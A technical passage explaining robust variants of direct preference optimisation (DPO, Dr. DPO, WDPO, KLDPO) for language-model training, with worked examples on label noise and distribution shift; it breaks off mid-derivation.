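# Robust preference optimisation for language models: from pairwise comparisons to ranked lists

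## Preference data, the DPO loss and what can be made robust

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training. The model can already answer questions, and its developers adjust it using judgements from people and other AI models about which answers are better. These judges make mistakes, and their preferences may differ from those of the model's eventual users. Robust preference optimisation is a family of changes to the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) that limit the harm from wrong or unrepresentative judgements.

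Until 2023, developers usually began by fitting a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to the judgements. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to skip the reward model and train on the judgements directly, with a loss no more complicated than a yes-or-no classifier's. The robust methods for pairs of responses start from this loss, known as the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss.

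### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the model produces four responses. Response A advises blotting the stain, soaking the shirt in cold water with detergent, and keeping it out of the dryer until the stain is gone. Response B gives the same advice but omits the warning about the dryer. Response C recommends a dry cleaner. Response D recommends a hot iron, which can make the stain permanent.

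A developer can show an annotator two of these four responses, say A and D, and ask which is better. This produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The developer can also ask the annotator to rank all four, perhaps as A, B, C, D. The responses then form a candidate list of length $K = 4$, and the label is the ranking. A preference pair is a candidate list with $K = 2$.

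A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons, and developers often split it into those pairs. For an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and made six pairs from each set, for a total of 150,000 pairs. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) instead keep each ranking whole, using UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with four responses to every prompt.

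### From a choice to a loss

To learn from choices, one needs a model of how annotators choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and it makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

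The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the four laundry answers A, B, C and D have scores 2, 1, 0 and −2, an annotator prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and A to D with probability $\sigma(4) = 0.98$. The model therefore includes some disagreement even when nobody misreads the question or clicks the wrong button. When annotators compare A with B, about one judgement in four favours B.

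DPO connects these hidden scores to the probabilities that a language model gives to its responses. The reinforcement-learning step described above looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high average score, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage. A constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

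$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is hopelessly expensive. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley–Terry looks only at the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit score, which anyone can compute from the two models:

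$$g(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training. The margin $m$ of a preference pair is the implicit score of the response labelled better minus that of the response labelled worse, and the DPO loss on the pair is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and training has made response A about 400 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and response B about 55 times less probable. (Over a response of 60 word-pieces, the first factor is an increase of only about ten per cent per piece.) The log-ratios are 6 and −4, the implicit scores are 0.6 and −0.4, and the margin is 1. The loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. It would be 0.693 at a margin of zero, where the two scores are equal, and 1.313 at a margin of −1, where the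 scores rank the responses in the opposite order to the label. The loss falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so when a pair has a single label, a larger margin always lowers the loss.

The gradient, meaning the direction and size of the correction that each pair contributes to training, shows why a wrong label is expensive:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

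Here $y^+$ is the response labelled better and $y^-$ is the other. The bracketed term raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the update. Suppose a model's implicit scores already match the hidden ones, so that A beats D by 4. If the label agrees, the factor is 0.018 and the pair barely changes the model. If the annotator clicked D by accident, the margin on the recorded label is −4 and the factor is 0.982, about 55 times as large. Removing the factor does not solve this problem, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model's output degenerate.

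### A ranking as a sequence of choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to a whole ranking. It treats the annotator as choosing the best response from the full list, then the best of those remaining, and so on until one is left. At each stage the chance of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its score. With the responses numbered in ranked order,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

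For the laundry answers, the annotator picks A from the four with probability 0.66, then B from the remaining three with probability 0.71, then C over D with probability 0.88. D is then the only answer left, so its factor is 1. The product, 0.41, is the probability of the full order A, B, C, D, which is high given that four answers can be ordered in 24 ways.

When $K = 2$, the second factor of the product is 1, so the product reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. The third choice in the laundry example, C over D, is also a Bradley–Terry comparison, with a score difference of 2.

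The cancellation that made DPO possible works here too, since $Z(x)$ appears in the numerator and denominator of every stage. Rafailov and colleagues gave the resulting loss in an appendix, and Wu and colleagues build on the same formula:

$$\ell_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ -g(x,y_i) + \log \sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{g(x,y_j)} \Big].$$

If the implicit scores are again 2, 1, 0 and −2, the stages contribute 0.42, 0.35 and 0.13 to the loss, for a total of 0.90. A ranking of $K$ responses has $K - 1$ such stages.

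### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Both losses apply to single examples. Ordinary training averages them over the dataset and minimises the average, which is sensible if the dataset resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops that assumption. It imagines an adversary who may replace the data distribution with another one close to it, and it minimises the average loss under the adversary's choice:

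$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big], \qquad \mathcal{U} = \big\{Q : D(Q, \hat P) \le \rho\big\}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of the recorded data, $z$ is one example, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The set $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set and $\rho$ is its radius. With a radius of zero, the adversary can only choose $\hat P$, which gives ordinary training. A large radius protects against larger departures from $\hat P$, but usually lowers performance when the recorded data were already reliable.

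Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They place it between two older approaches. Stochastic programming assumes a single known distribution, while classical robust optimisation ignores probabilities and optimises for the worst outcome, which can make it too cautious to be useful. Early ambiguity sets, like Scarf's, fixed only a few averages. Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so these sets included many that the data plainly ruled out. Researchers therefore turned to sets defined as a ball around the observed distribution, as in the formula above.

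The result depends on the choice of $D$. A toy dataset of four equally weighted preference pairs with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 has an average loss of 0.65.

**Total variation** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. A ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary move up to a tenth of the probability. Within the dataset, the adversary raises the average loss most by moving that tenth from the easiest pair to the hardest, which gives weights of 15, 25, 25 and 35 per cent and an average loss of 0.79. Moving probability to a near-duplicate uses as much of the radius as moving it to an unrelated example. Strictly, the adversary could also move that tenth to an example outside the dataset, but Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature uses a restricted version that forbids this.

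**Kullback–Leibler divergence** (KL) is the average of $\log (q/p)$ over the new distribution, where $p$ and $q$ are the old and new probabilities of an example. It is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an example the old one excludes. Inside a KL ball around the data, the adversary can therefore only reweight observed examples, which Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* as reweighting within a budget. The worst-case weights rise exponentially with the loss. In the toy dataset, a radius of about 0.025 gives weights of 20, 21, 25 and 34 per cent and raises the average loss to 0.77.

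**Wasserstein distance** measures both how much probability moves and how far. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on the amount of sand and the distance it travels. The adversary can shift every example slightly or a tenth of them ten times as far. The shifted examples need not be in the dataset, so a question about red wine on cotton can become one about red wine on linen that no annotator ever saw. Someone has to define the distance between two prompts or two responses, and a poor definition protects against the wrong changes. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) offers some evidence that allowing such changes is useful, because in a numerical test it found more realistic worst cases with a Wasserstein set than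 with one built on Burg entropy, a relative of KL.

These differences are stark when the uncertainty is about a single label. A dataset normally holds one label per pair, so the recorded label distribution puts probability 1 on, for example, "A is better". A KL ball of any radius around that distribution contains only the distribution itself, because reweighting cannot raise the probability of "D is better" above zero. An unrestricted total variation ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary give the opposite label a probability of 0.1. Wasserstein distance gives the same result here. As Jian and Yang (2026) point out in *TPO*, it coincides with total variation when all distinct outcomes are equally far apart, and with two possible labels there is only one distance to set.

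### What each level allows to change

A distance settles how far the adversary may go. It leaves open which part of the data the adversary may touch. For that it helps to write the distribution of preference data as a product, following the factorisation that Jian and Yang use:

$$P(\text{example}) = \underbrace{\alpha_g}_{\text{group share}} \times \underbrace{P_g(x)}_{\text{prompt}} \times \underbrace{P_g(y_1,\dots,y_K \mid x)}_{\text{responses given the prompt}} \times \underbrace{P_g(\text{label} \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_K)}_{\text{label given the responses}}.$$

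The factors, read from left to right, describe how an example is generated. Each example belongs to a group $g$ of users, annotators or topics, and the group determines which prompts are common. A model then writes the responses, and a judge labels them. Jian and Yang write this factorisation for pairs, and it applies unchanged to lists. Each level of robustness corresponds to the factor that the adversary may alter.

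| Level | What may change | What the adversary could do to the laundry data |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The distribution of whole examples: prompt, responses and label together | Give more weight to the pairs that the model gets wrong, whatever they are about |
| Group | The group shares $\alpha_g$ | Raise professional launderers from a tenth of the annotators to half |
| Prompt | The prompt distribution $P_g(x)$ | Replace questions about cotton with questions about silk |
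| Pair | The label on a fixed prompt and two fixed responses | Record D as better than A |
| Ranking label | The ranking of a fixed prompt's fixed candidate list | Swap A and B, or put D first |

The pair level and the ranking-label level concern the same factor and differ in list length. No level in the table covers the third factor, the responses. Jian and Yang do not address it because the response pairs in a finished dataset do not change. That reasoning fails when the model generates new responses during training, because the response distribution then changes with the model. Wu and colleagues analyse this online setting separately.

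Whether the dataset level includes all the others in practice depends on the distance, even though a change to any factor changes the whole. An adversary with a KL ball over whole examples can double the weight of a pair labelled "A over D", or nearly erase it, but cannot produce the pair "D over A" unless the data already contain one. A set that permits every sort of change also contains combinations that will never occur, and some of the training effort goes into handling them.

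### Noise and shift

The levels in the table cover two different troubles. Label noise means that recorded preferences differ from the true ones, as when a tired annotator ranks the hot iron first. Distribution shift means that the data are right but unrepresentative: the annotators judged the cotton questions correctly, and then the users turned out to own silk. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) sets the two out as steps in a chain:

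$$P_0 \;\xrightarrow{\text{contamination}}\; P_{\text{train}} \;\xrightarrow{\text{sampling}}\; \hat P \;\xrightarrow{\text{shift}}\; P_{\text{test}}.$$

Contamination changes the clean distribution $P_0$ into the one that produces the training data. The finite dataset is a sample from this contaminated distribution. Shift is the difference between that dataset and the conditions in which the model is used.

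Blanchet and colleagues argue that the two ends of this chain call for opposite attitudes. Shift happens after training, so the adversary moves last and the trainer had better be pessimistic. This gives the min–max problem of DRO. Contamination happens before training, so the trainer moves last and can try to undo the damage. That leads to a min–min problem, in which the trainer looks for the model and the plausible clean distribution that fit each other best:

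$$\min_\theta \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big].$$

The set $\mathcal{R}$ holds the distributions that the data might have had before the contamination.

In the toy dataset, a pessimistic formulation with a KL budget of 0.025 raises the weight of the pair with a loss of 1.5 from 25 to 34 per cent, while an optimistic one with the same budget lowers it to about 17 per cent. Lowering the weight is right if the pair has a wrong label, but if the pair comes from a neglected group of users, it reduces the influence of the people who need attention. We cannot distinguish these cases from the loss alone. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes the same split, with worst-case formulations emphasising high-loss examples and optimistic ones suppressing them. It also notes that the optimistic formulation resembles well-known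 robust estimators but does not itself carry a worst-case guarantee.

The division is less clean than this suggests, for at least two reasons. First, if a fraction $r$ of the data comes from an arbitrary contaminating source, the clean distribution lies within total-variation distance $r$ of the contaminated one. Kuhn and colleagues therefore consider a total-variation ball a natural place to search for it. Ignoring sampling error, the worst-case loss over a ball of that radius is an upper bound on the loss on clean data, so reducing the worst-case loss lowers that bound. The bound may be loose, since the ball also contains distributions worse than the recorded data.

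The other reason is that noise and disagreement can look the same in the data. A professional launderer may rank the dry cleaner last for good reasons, but this looks like an error rather than a difference between groups unless the dataset records who the annotator was. Jian and Yang put noisy feedback and differing preferences within a group in one category for much the same reason, since both change the probability of the label given the responses.

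### Why the labels on methods disagree

An objective's purpose can suggest one category and its mathematical form another, so authors classify the same methods differently. Wu and colleagues place Dr. DPO, which reweights training pairs to cope with noisy ones, among methods that perturb the dataset distribution. Jian and Yang call Dr. DPO "preference-level" and group it with rDPO, which corrects for randomly flipped labels. They classify WDPO and KLDPO, which use Wasserstein and KL balls around the whole preference distribution, as "overall".

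Jian and Yang classify methods by the fault they are meant to cure, and Dr. DPO does target noise in the preference data. Wu and colleagues classify them by which distribution changes. Neither is wrong, but the first approach groups two different operations together. Dr. DPO changes how much each recorded pair counts, whereas rDPO changes the assumption about each pair's label built into the loss. This report classifies methods by what the objective formally perturbs, which places Dr. DPO, WDPO and KLDPO at the dataset level and rDPO at the pair level.

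## Dr. DPO: reweighting the dataset against noisy pairs

Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", reweights the recorded pairs to limit the damage from wrong labels, and it adds a single line of code to DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced it alongside a claim that ordinary DPO already resists a different kind of noise. (They are a separate group from the Wu and colleagues behind the listwise method.)

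### Poor responses and wrong orderings

Pointwise noise is a response that is irrelevant or incoherent regardless of what it is compared with, such as a reply to the red wine question that rambles about vineyards. Pairwise noise occurs when the label puts the worse response first, for example by ranking the hot iron (D) above blotting and soaking (A).

In the experiments, the two kinds of noise enter at different stages. Before DPO, developers usually fine-tune the model on good responses alone, and the result serves as both the starting point and the reference model. Wu, Xie and colleagues added pointwise noise only at this earlier stage and left the preference pairs unchanged. Their pointwise experiments therefore tested a faulty reference model, which is narrower than their definition of pointwise noise.

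### The DRO problem inside ordinary DPO

The argument about pointwise noise takes the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO and replaces its penalty for leaving the reference model with a hard limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \eta.$$

This has the parts of a DRO problem: a central distribution, a KL ball of radius $\eta$ around it, and a search inside the ball for an extreme average. The standard way to solve it is to attach a multiplier $\beta$ to the limit, which turns the limit back into a penalty of strength $\beta$. The solution is then the familiar $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and solving for the score gives the DPO loss as before. DPO's $\beta$ is thus the multiplier of a KL constraint, and each radius has a matching $\beta$:

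$$\beta^*(\eta) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]}{2\eta}}.$$

A larger radius means a smaller $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives the four laundry answers equal probability. Their scores of 2, 1, 0 and −2 have a variance of 2.19, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 3.3, and a radius of 0.4 to half that. Wu, Xie and colleagues state this relation between the radius and $\beta$ as an equality, but it is only approximate and holds for small radii. The actual divergences at those two values of $\beta$ are 0.08 and 0.26, rather than 0.1 and 0.4.

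They concluded that a noisier reference model needs a wider search and therefore a smaller $\beta$. They tested this on IMDB film reviews with GPT-2-large, using a sentiment classifier to supply the reward. When all the early fine-tuning data came from the unrefined model, a $\beta$ of 0.01 worked better than 0.1. On Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues between people and an AI assistant, they fine-tuned the reference model on varying shares of rejected responses, and the best $\beta$ fell as that share rose.

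These results support the advice about $\beta$ more than they support the DRO interpretation. There is no adversary here, because the distribution that changes is the language model being trained, and it is chosen to maximise reward rather than loss. One can also explain the results without DRO, since a small $\beta$ penalises the model less for moving away from a bad starting point.

Changing $\beta$ does not repair wrong labels. When the same researchers flipped 40 per cent of the IMDB labels, a model trained with a lower $\beta$ still performed worse than one trained without flips. They proposed Dr. DPO to address this problem.

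### The loss and its weights

Dr. DPO applies a second KL ball, this time to the dataset of pairs:

$$\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \hat P) \le \eta'.$$

The same multiplier technique, with a new multiplier $\beta'$ held fixed, gives the loss on $N$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'} \Big).$$

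At the default $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO takes the logarithm of the average of $\sigma(m_i)$, the probability that the model assigns to each recorded label. DPO averages the logarithms of these probabilities instead. Because $\log \sigma(m)$ has no lower limit, one badly wrong label can make DPO's average arbitrarily low, but it can reduce the average probability in Dr. DPO by at most $1/N$.

The weights come from differentiating the loss. The outer logarithm contributes one over the average. Each term inside contributes $\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}$ times the gradient of $\log \sigma(m_i)$, with a factor of $1/\beta'$ that cancels the $\beta'$ in front. The result is the DPO gradient with a weight on each pair:

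$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO},i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sigma(m_j)^{1/\beta'}}.$$

A high loss means a small $\sigma(m_i)$, so pairs with high loss lose weight. The toy dataset of four pairs, with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5, shows how much (each entry is a share of the total weight, in per cent):

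| $\beta'$ | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (DPO) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 32 | 29 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 | 38 | 31 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 33 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 88 | 12 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |

As $\beta'$ grows without limit, the weights become equal and Dr. DPO becomes DPO. As $\beta'$ approaches zero, the pair that the model already fits best takes all the weight. The model has little left to learn from that pair, so training slows down.

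The size of a pair's correction depends on both this weight and DPO's own factor $\sigma(-m)$, which made the correction from the flipped label "D over A" 55 times as large as the one from the correct label. At $\beta' = 1$ the product of the two factors is $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.018 at both the correct label's margin of 4 and the flipped label's margin of −4, so the two corrections are the same size. At $\beta' = 0.5$ the flipped label's correction is 1/55 the size of the correct label's. In general, corrections are largest for pairs with a margin of $-\log \beta'$, which is zero at the default $\beta' = 1$, where the model has no preference.

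### An optimistic objective with a pessimistic name

Dr. DPO's inner search finds the nearby dataset that the model fits best, although Wu, Xie and colleagues describe the method as optimising against worst-case pairs. The search favours the best fit because the formula maximises the log-likelihood, which is the loss with its sign reversed. Dr. DPO therefore belongs with the min–min problems that Blanchet and colleagues recommend for contaminated data. Reversing the sign in the exponential weighting would make the method pessimistic and raise the hardest toy pair's share of the weight from 9 to 50 per cent. WDPO and KLDPO, the methods of *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), are pessimistic because they are designed for a shift in preferences.

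The optimistic direction suits mislabelled data because a pessimistic method would give the errors the most weight. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) had studied both directions in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, using one formula with a "tilt" $t$ that gives high-loss examples more weight when positive and less when negative. Dr. DPO is their formula with $t = -1/\beta'$, applied to the DPO loss. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the targets in a drug-activity regression with random values, ordinary training had a test error of 2.83. A negative tilt reduced it to 1.10, close to the 1.07 from training only on the clean examples. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, later gave theoretical guarantees for negative tilt when the training data contain noisy outliers.

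The guarantee in the Dr. DPO paper is less useful. The paper claims an upper bound on the loss under any distribution in the KL ball, but its proof uses the log-likelihood in place of the loss. The inequality therefore means that no distribution in the ball has a higher average log-likelihood than the best one. With the signs corrected, this gives a lower bound on the loss, but a robustness guarantee needs an upper bound.

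Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, require a flipped pair's influence on the trained model to fall to zero as the label becomes more extremely wrong. They report that Dr. DPO fails this test, with the same non-zero limit as DPO. This seems to conflict with the weight above, which goes to zero as the margin falls. The difference may come from the denominator. Their general formula for influence evaluates the loss on flipped pairs alone, and a pair on its own always has a weight of 1 because it is compared only with itself. Across a whole dataset, the correct pairs keep the denominator large, so the flipped pair's weight goes to zero. Their proposed remedy, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a flipped pair's gradient by $\sigma(m)^\gamma$, which is the same damping as Dr. DPO's when $\gamma = 1/\beta'$.

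In the published pseudocode for Dr. DPO, the denominator is an average over a training batch, so the protection against noisy pairs depends on each batch containing enough correct pairs.

### What the experiments found

The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, and the Anthropic HH dialogues. Wu, Xie and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses at random in 0 to 40 per cent of the training pairs, then trained for one epoch with $\beta = 0.1$. They measured preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response had the higher implicit score. They also measured a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the preferred one in the dataset. The baselines included rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate. All figures are percentages:

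| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, 0% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Two other baselines were cDPO, which softens the labels, and IPO, which replaces the logistic loss. cDPO performed about as well as DPO, with an accuracy of 63.5 per cent without flips and 55.3 per cent at the highest flip rate. IPO was more accurate than DPO, by an average of 3.8 per cent in relative terms.

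Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate, but it already had most of its lead over DPO before any labels were flipped. It was 2.6 points ahead of DPO with no flips and 3.6 points ahead with 40 per cent of labels flipped. Between those two rates, its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. One plausible reason for the lead with no flips is that HH already contained noisy labels. Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that over a quarter of its feedback is inconsistent.

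The win rates are stranger, because Dr. DPO's rose when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. It went from 56.7 to 61.7 per cent, and from 53.6 to 56.7 per cent in a second set of results at a temperature of 0.7. Resistance to noise could explain an unchanged win rate, but not a higher one. Variation between runs or a quirk in how GPT-4 judges responses may have contributed. The tables have no error bars to help settle this, so the accuracy results are better evidence.

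The other experiments point the same way:

- On LLaMA2-13B, a larger model, the win rate was 63.7 per cent for Dr. DPO, 60.5 for rDPO, 59.1 for DPO and 53.5 for cDPO.
- On Reddit summaries with no reported label flips, Dr. DPO's best win rate across five sampling temperatures was 71.3 per cent, against 46.7 for DPO at the same temperature.
- On MT-Bench, a question set that GPT-4 grades, Dr. DPO beat DPO with and without flips. IPO beat it only without them.
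- When the researchers masked or replaced 5 to 15 per cent of the word-pieces in HH, Dr. DPO's accuracy was 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than DPO's. This test came closest to pointwise noise in the training text itself, and its gains were the smallest.

The best $\beta'$ fell as the flip rate rose, but the researchers recommend 1 as a default and acknowledge that other datasets may need tuning.

### A correct label from a rare population

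These experiments used only random label flips. A harder case is a correct label that looks wrong because the training data contains few similar examples.

Suppose most of the laundry data concern cotton, and the model has learned that soaking the shirt (A) beats taking it to a dry cleaner (C). A few prompts concern a delicate silk shirt, for which annotators correctly prefer the dry cleaner. The model still favours soaking, so the silk pairs have a margin of −2. A cotton pair with a flipped label also has a margin of −2. At $\beta' = 1$, both receive about a seventh of the weight of an ordinary cotton pair with a margin of 2. The weight depends only on the margin, so at that point in training Dr. DPO cannot distinguish the correct silk pair from the mislabelled cotton pair.

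Further training may separate the silk pairs from the flipped cotton pairs. The model starts out identical to the reference, so all margins are zero and the silk pairs begin with full weight. They are also consistent with one another and share the word "silk", so the model can learn them without unlearning cotton. Their weight then recovers as their margins rise. The flipped cotton pairs contradict many correct pairs about similar shirts, so their margins tend to stay low. The silk pairs' recovery takes time, and a smaller $\beta'$ makes it harder. At $\beta' = 0.5$, the silk pair has one fifty-fifth of the ordinary pair's weight.

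No such recovery is possible when people disagree about the same prompt and nothing in the text identifies them. In the Bradley–Terry example, 73 per cent of annotators preferred A to B and 27 per cent preferred B, with no mistakes on either side. DPO fits this split with a margin of 1, the true score difference. At $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO instead maximises

$$0.73\,\sigma(m) + 0.27\,\sigma(-m) = 0.27 + 0.46\,\sigma(m),$$

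which keeps rising as the margin grows. There is no finite best margin, and only the end of training or the model's other commitments stop it from growing. At $\beta' = 2$ the best margin is 2, twice the true value. Dr. DPO therefore exaggerates the majority's preference even when every label is honest. This helps if the 27 per cent were slips of the mouse, and it erases a real minority if they were not.

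The same calculation explains why Dr. DPO can tolerate 40 per cent random flips, since the correct label still has a majority. When the majority is wrong, Dr. DPO reinforces the error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in models that train on the majority vote of their own answers. They conclude that one generally cannot identify a wrong majority without outside supervision.

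Fujisawa and colleagues explicitly assume that a perfectly fitted model would give flipped pairs a probability near zero, which would make errors detectable. This holds for the hot iron, where a "D over A" label has a probability of 0.02. But it fails for close calls, since "B over A" has a probability of 0.27 even when the model is exactly right.

Two modifications address parts of the problem. Wang and colleagues calculate the weights separately within each prompt, so a silk prompt cannot lose its share to the cotton prompts. Their version matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests on mathematical and knowledge questions. But it needs several pairs per prompt, because a prompt's only pair would always receive a weight of 1. Li and colleagues use two tilts, which can suppress outliers within each group while raising the weight of groups with high loss. This would protect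 the silk owners from both the noise and the cotton majority if the dataset records which group each pair belongs to.

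## WDPO and KLDPO: guarding against a shift in the whole preference distribution

WDPO and KLDPO are meant for models whose users' preferences differ from the annotators'. Both apply DRO to the DPO loss, WDPO with a Wasserstein ball and KLDPO with a Kullback–Leibler ball. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues introduced them in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, which gives the example of a user who asks for help with stress at work. One response offers sympathy, and the other suggests prioritising tasks and talking to a manager. If most annotators favour sympathy, a model trained with DPO learns to offer it, and users who wanted practical advice are disappointed.

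### One distribution for prompts, responses and labels

Xu and colleagues treat the dataset as draws from a single joint distribution, with the same factors as the product given earlier except for the groups:

$$P(z) = \mu(x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)\;P^*(c \mid x, y_1, y_2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of prompts, and the reference model generates the two responses independently. The label $c$ is 1 if the annotator prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise, with probabilities $P^*$ from the Bradley–Terry model. WDPO and KLDPO put a ball of radius $\rho$ around the whole product, so the adversary may change the prompts, responses and labels together within that single radius.

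In principle, even the KL ball includes changes in annotators' preferences. Bradley–Terry gives both labels a positive probability, so the adversary can raise the share of annotators who prefer laundry answer B to A from 27 to 40 per cent. If the data contained only that comparison, this would require a radius of about 0.04. But in a finite dataset with one label per pair, the KL adversary can only give more weight to pairs on which the annotator happened to take the minority view.

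### KLDPO: from a worst case to batch weights

Suppose the dataset has $n$ pairs with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$. The adversary chooses weights $q_i$ that add up to 1 and maximise $\sum_i q_i \ell_i$, subject to the KL limit $\sum_i q_i \log(n q_i) \le \rho$. Attaching a multiplier $\tau$ to the KL limit and $\nu$ to the condition on the sum, then setting the derivative for each $q_i$ to zero, gives

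$$\ell_i - \tau\big(\log(n q_i) + 1\big) - \nu = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The multiplier $\tau$ acts as a temperature. A high value keeps the weights nearly equal, and a low value concentrates them on the pairs with the highest losses. At each training step, KLDPO computes the DPO losses in a batch, converts them into these weights, and updates the model on the weighted sum.

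The algorithm departs from the original problem in two ways. First, it fixes the temperature $\tau$, whereas the exact solution fixes the radius $\rho$ and computes $\tau$ from the current losses. With $\tau$ fixed, the effective radius changes during training. It is zero at the start, when every pair has a loss of 0.693, and grows as the losses spread out. Second, a pair's weight depends only on the losses in its batch. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, and the few pairs on each one would give very noisy weights. Xu and colleagues therefore collect the losses from all the processors before computing the weights.

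The weights also change what the model learns when annotators disagree. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer A to B, DPO's best margin is the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1 for the 73 per cent in the laundry example. If training recomputes KLDPO's weights at every step and treats them as constants in the gradient, the best margin becomes

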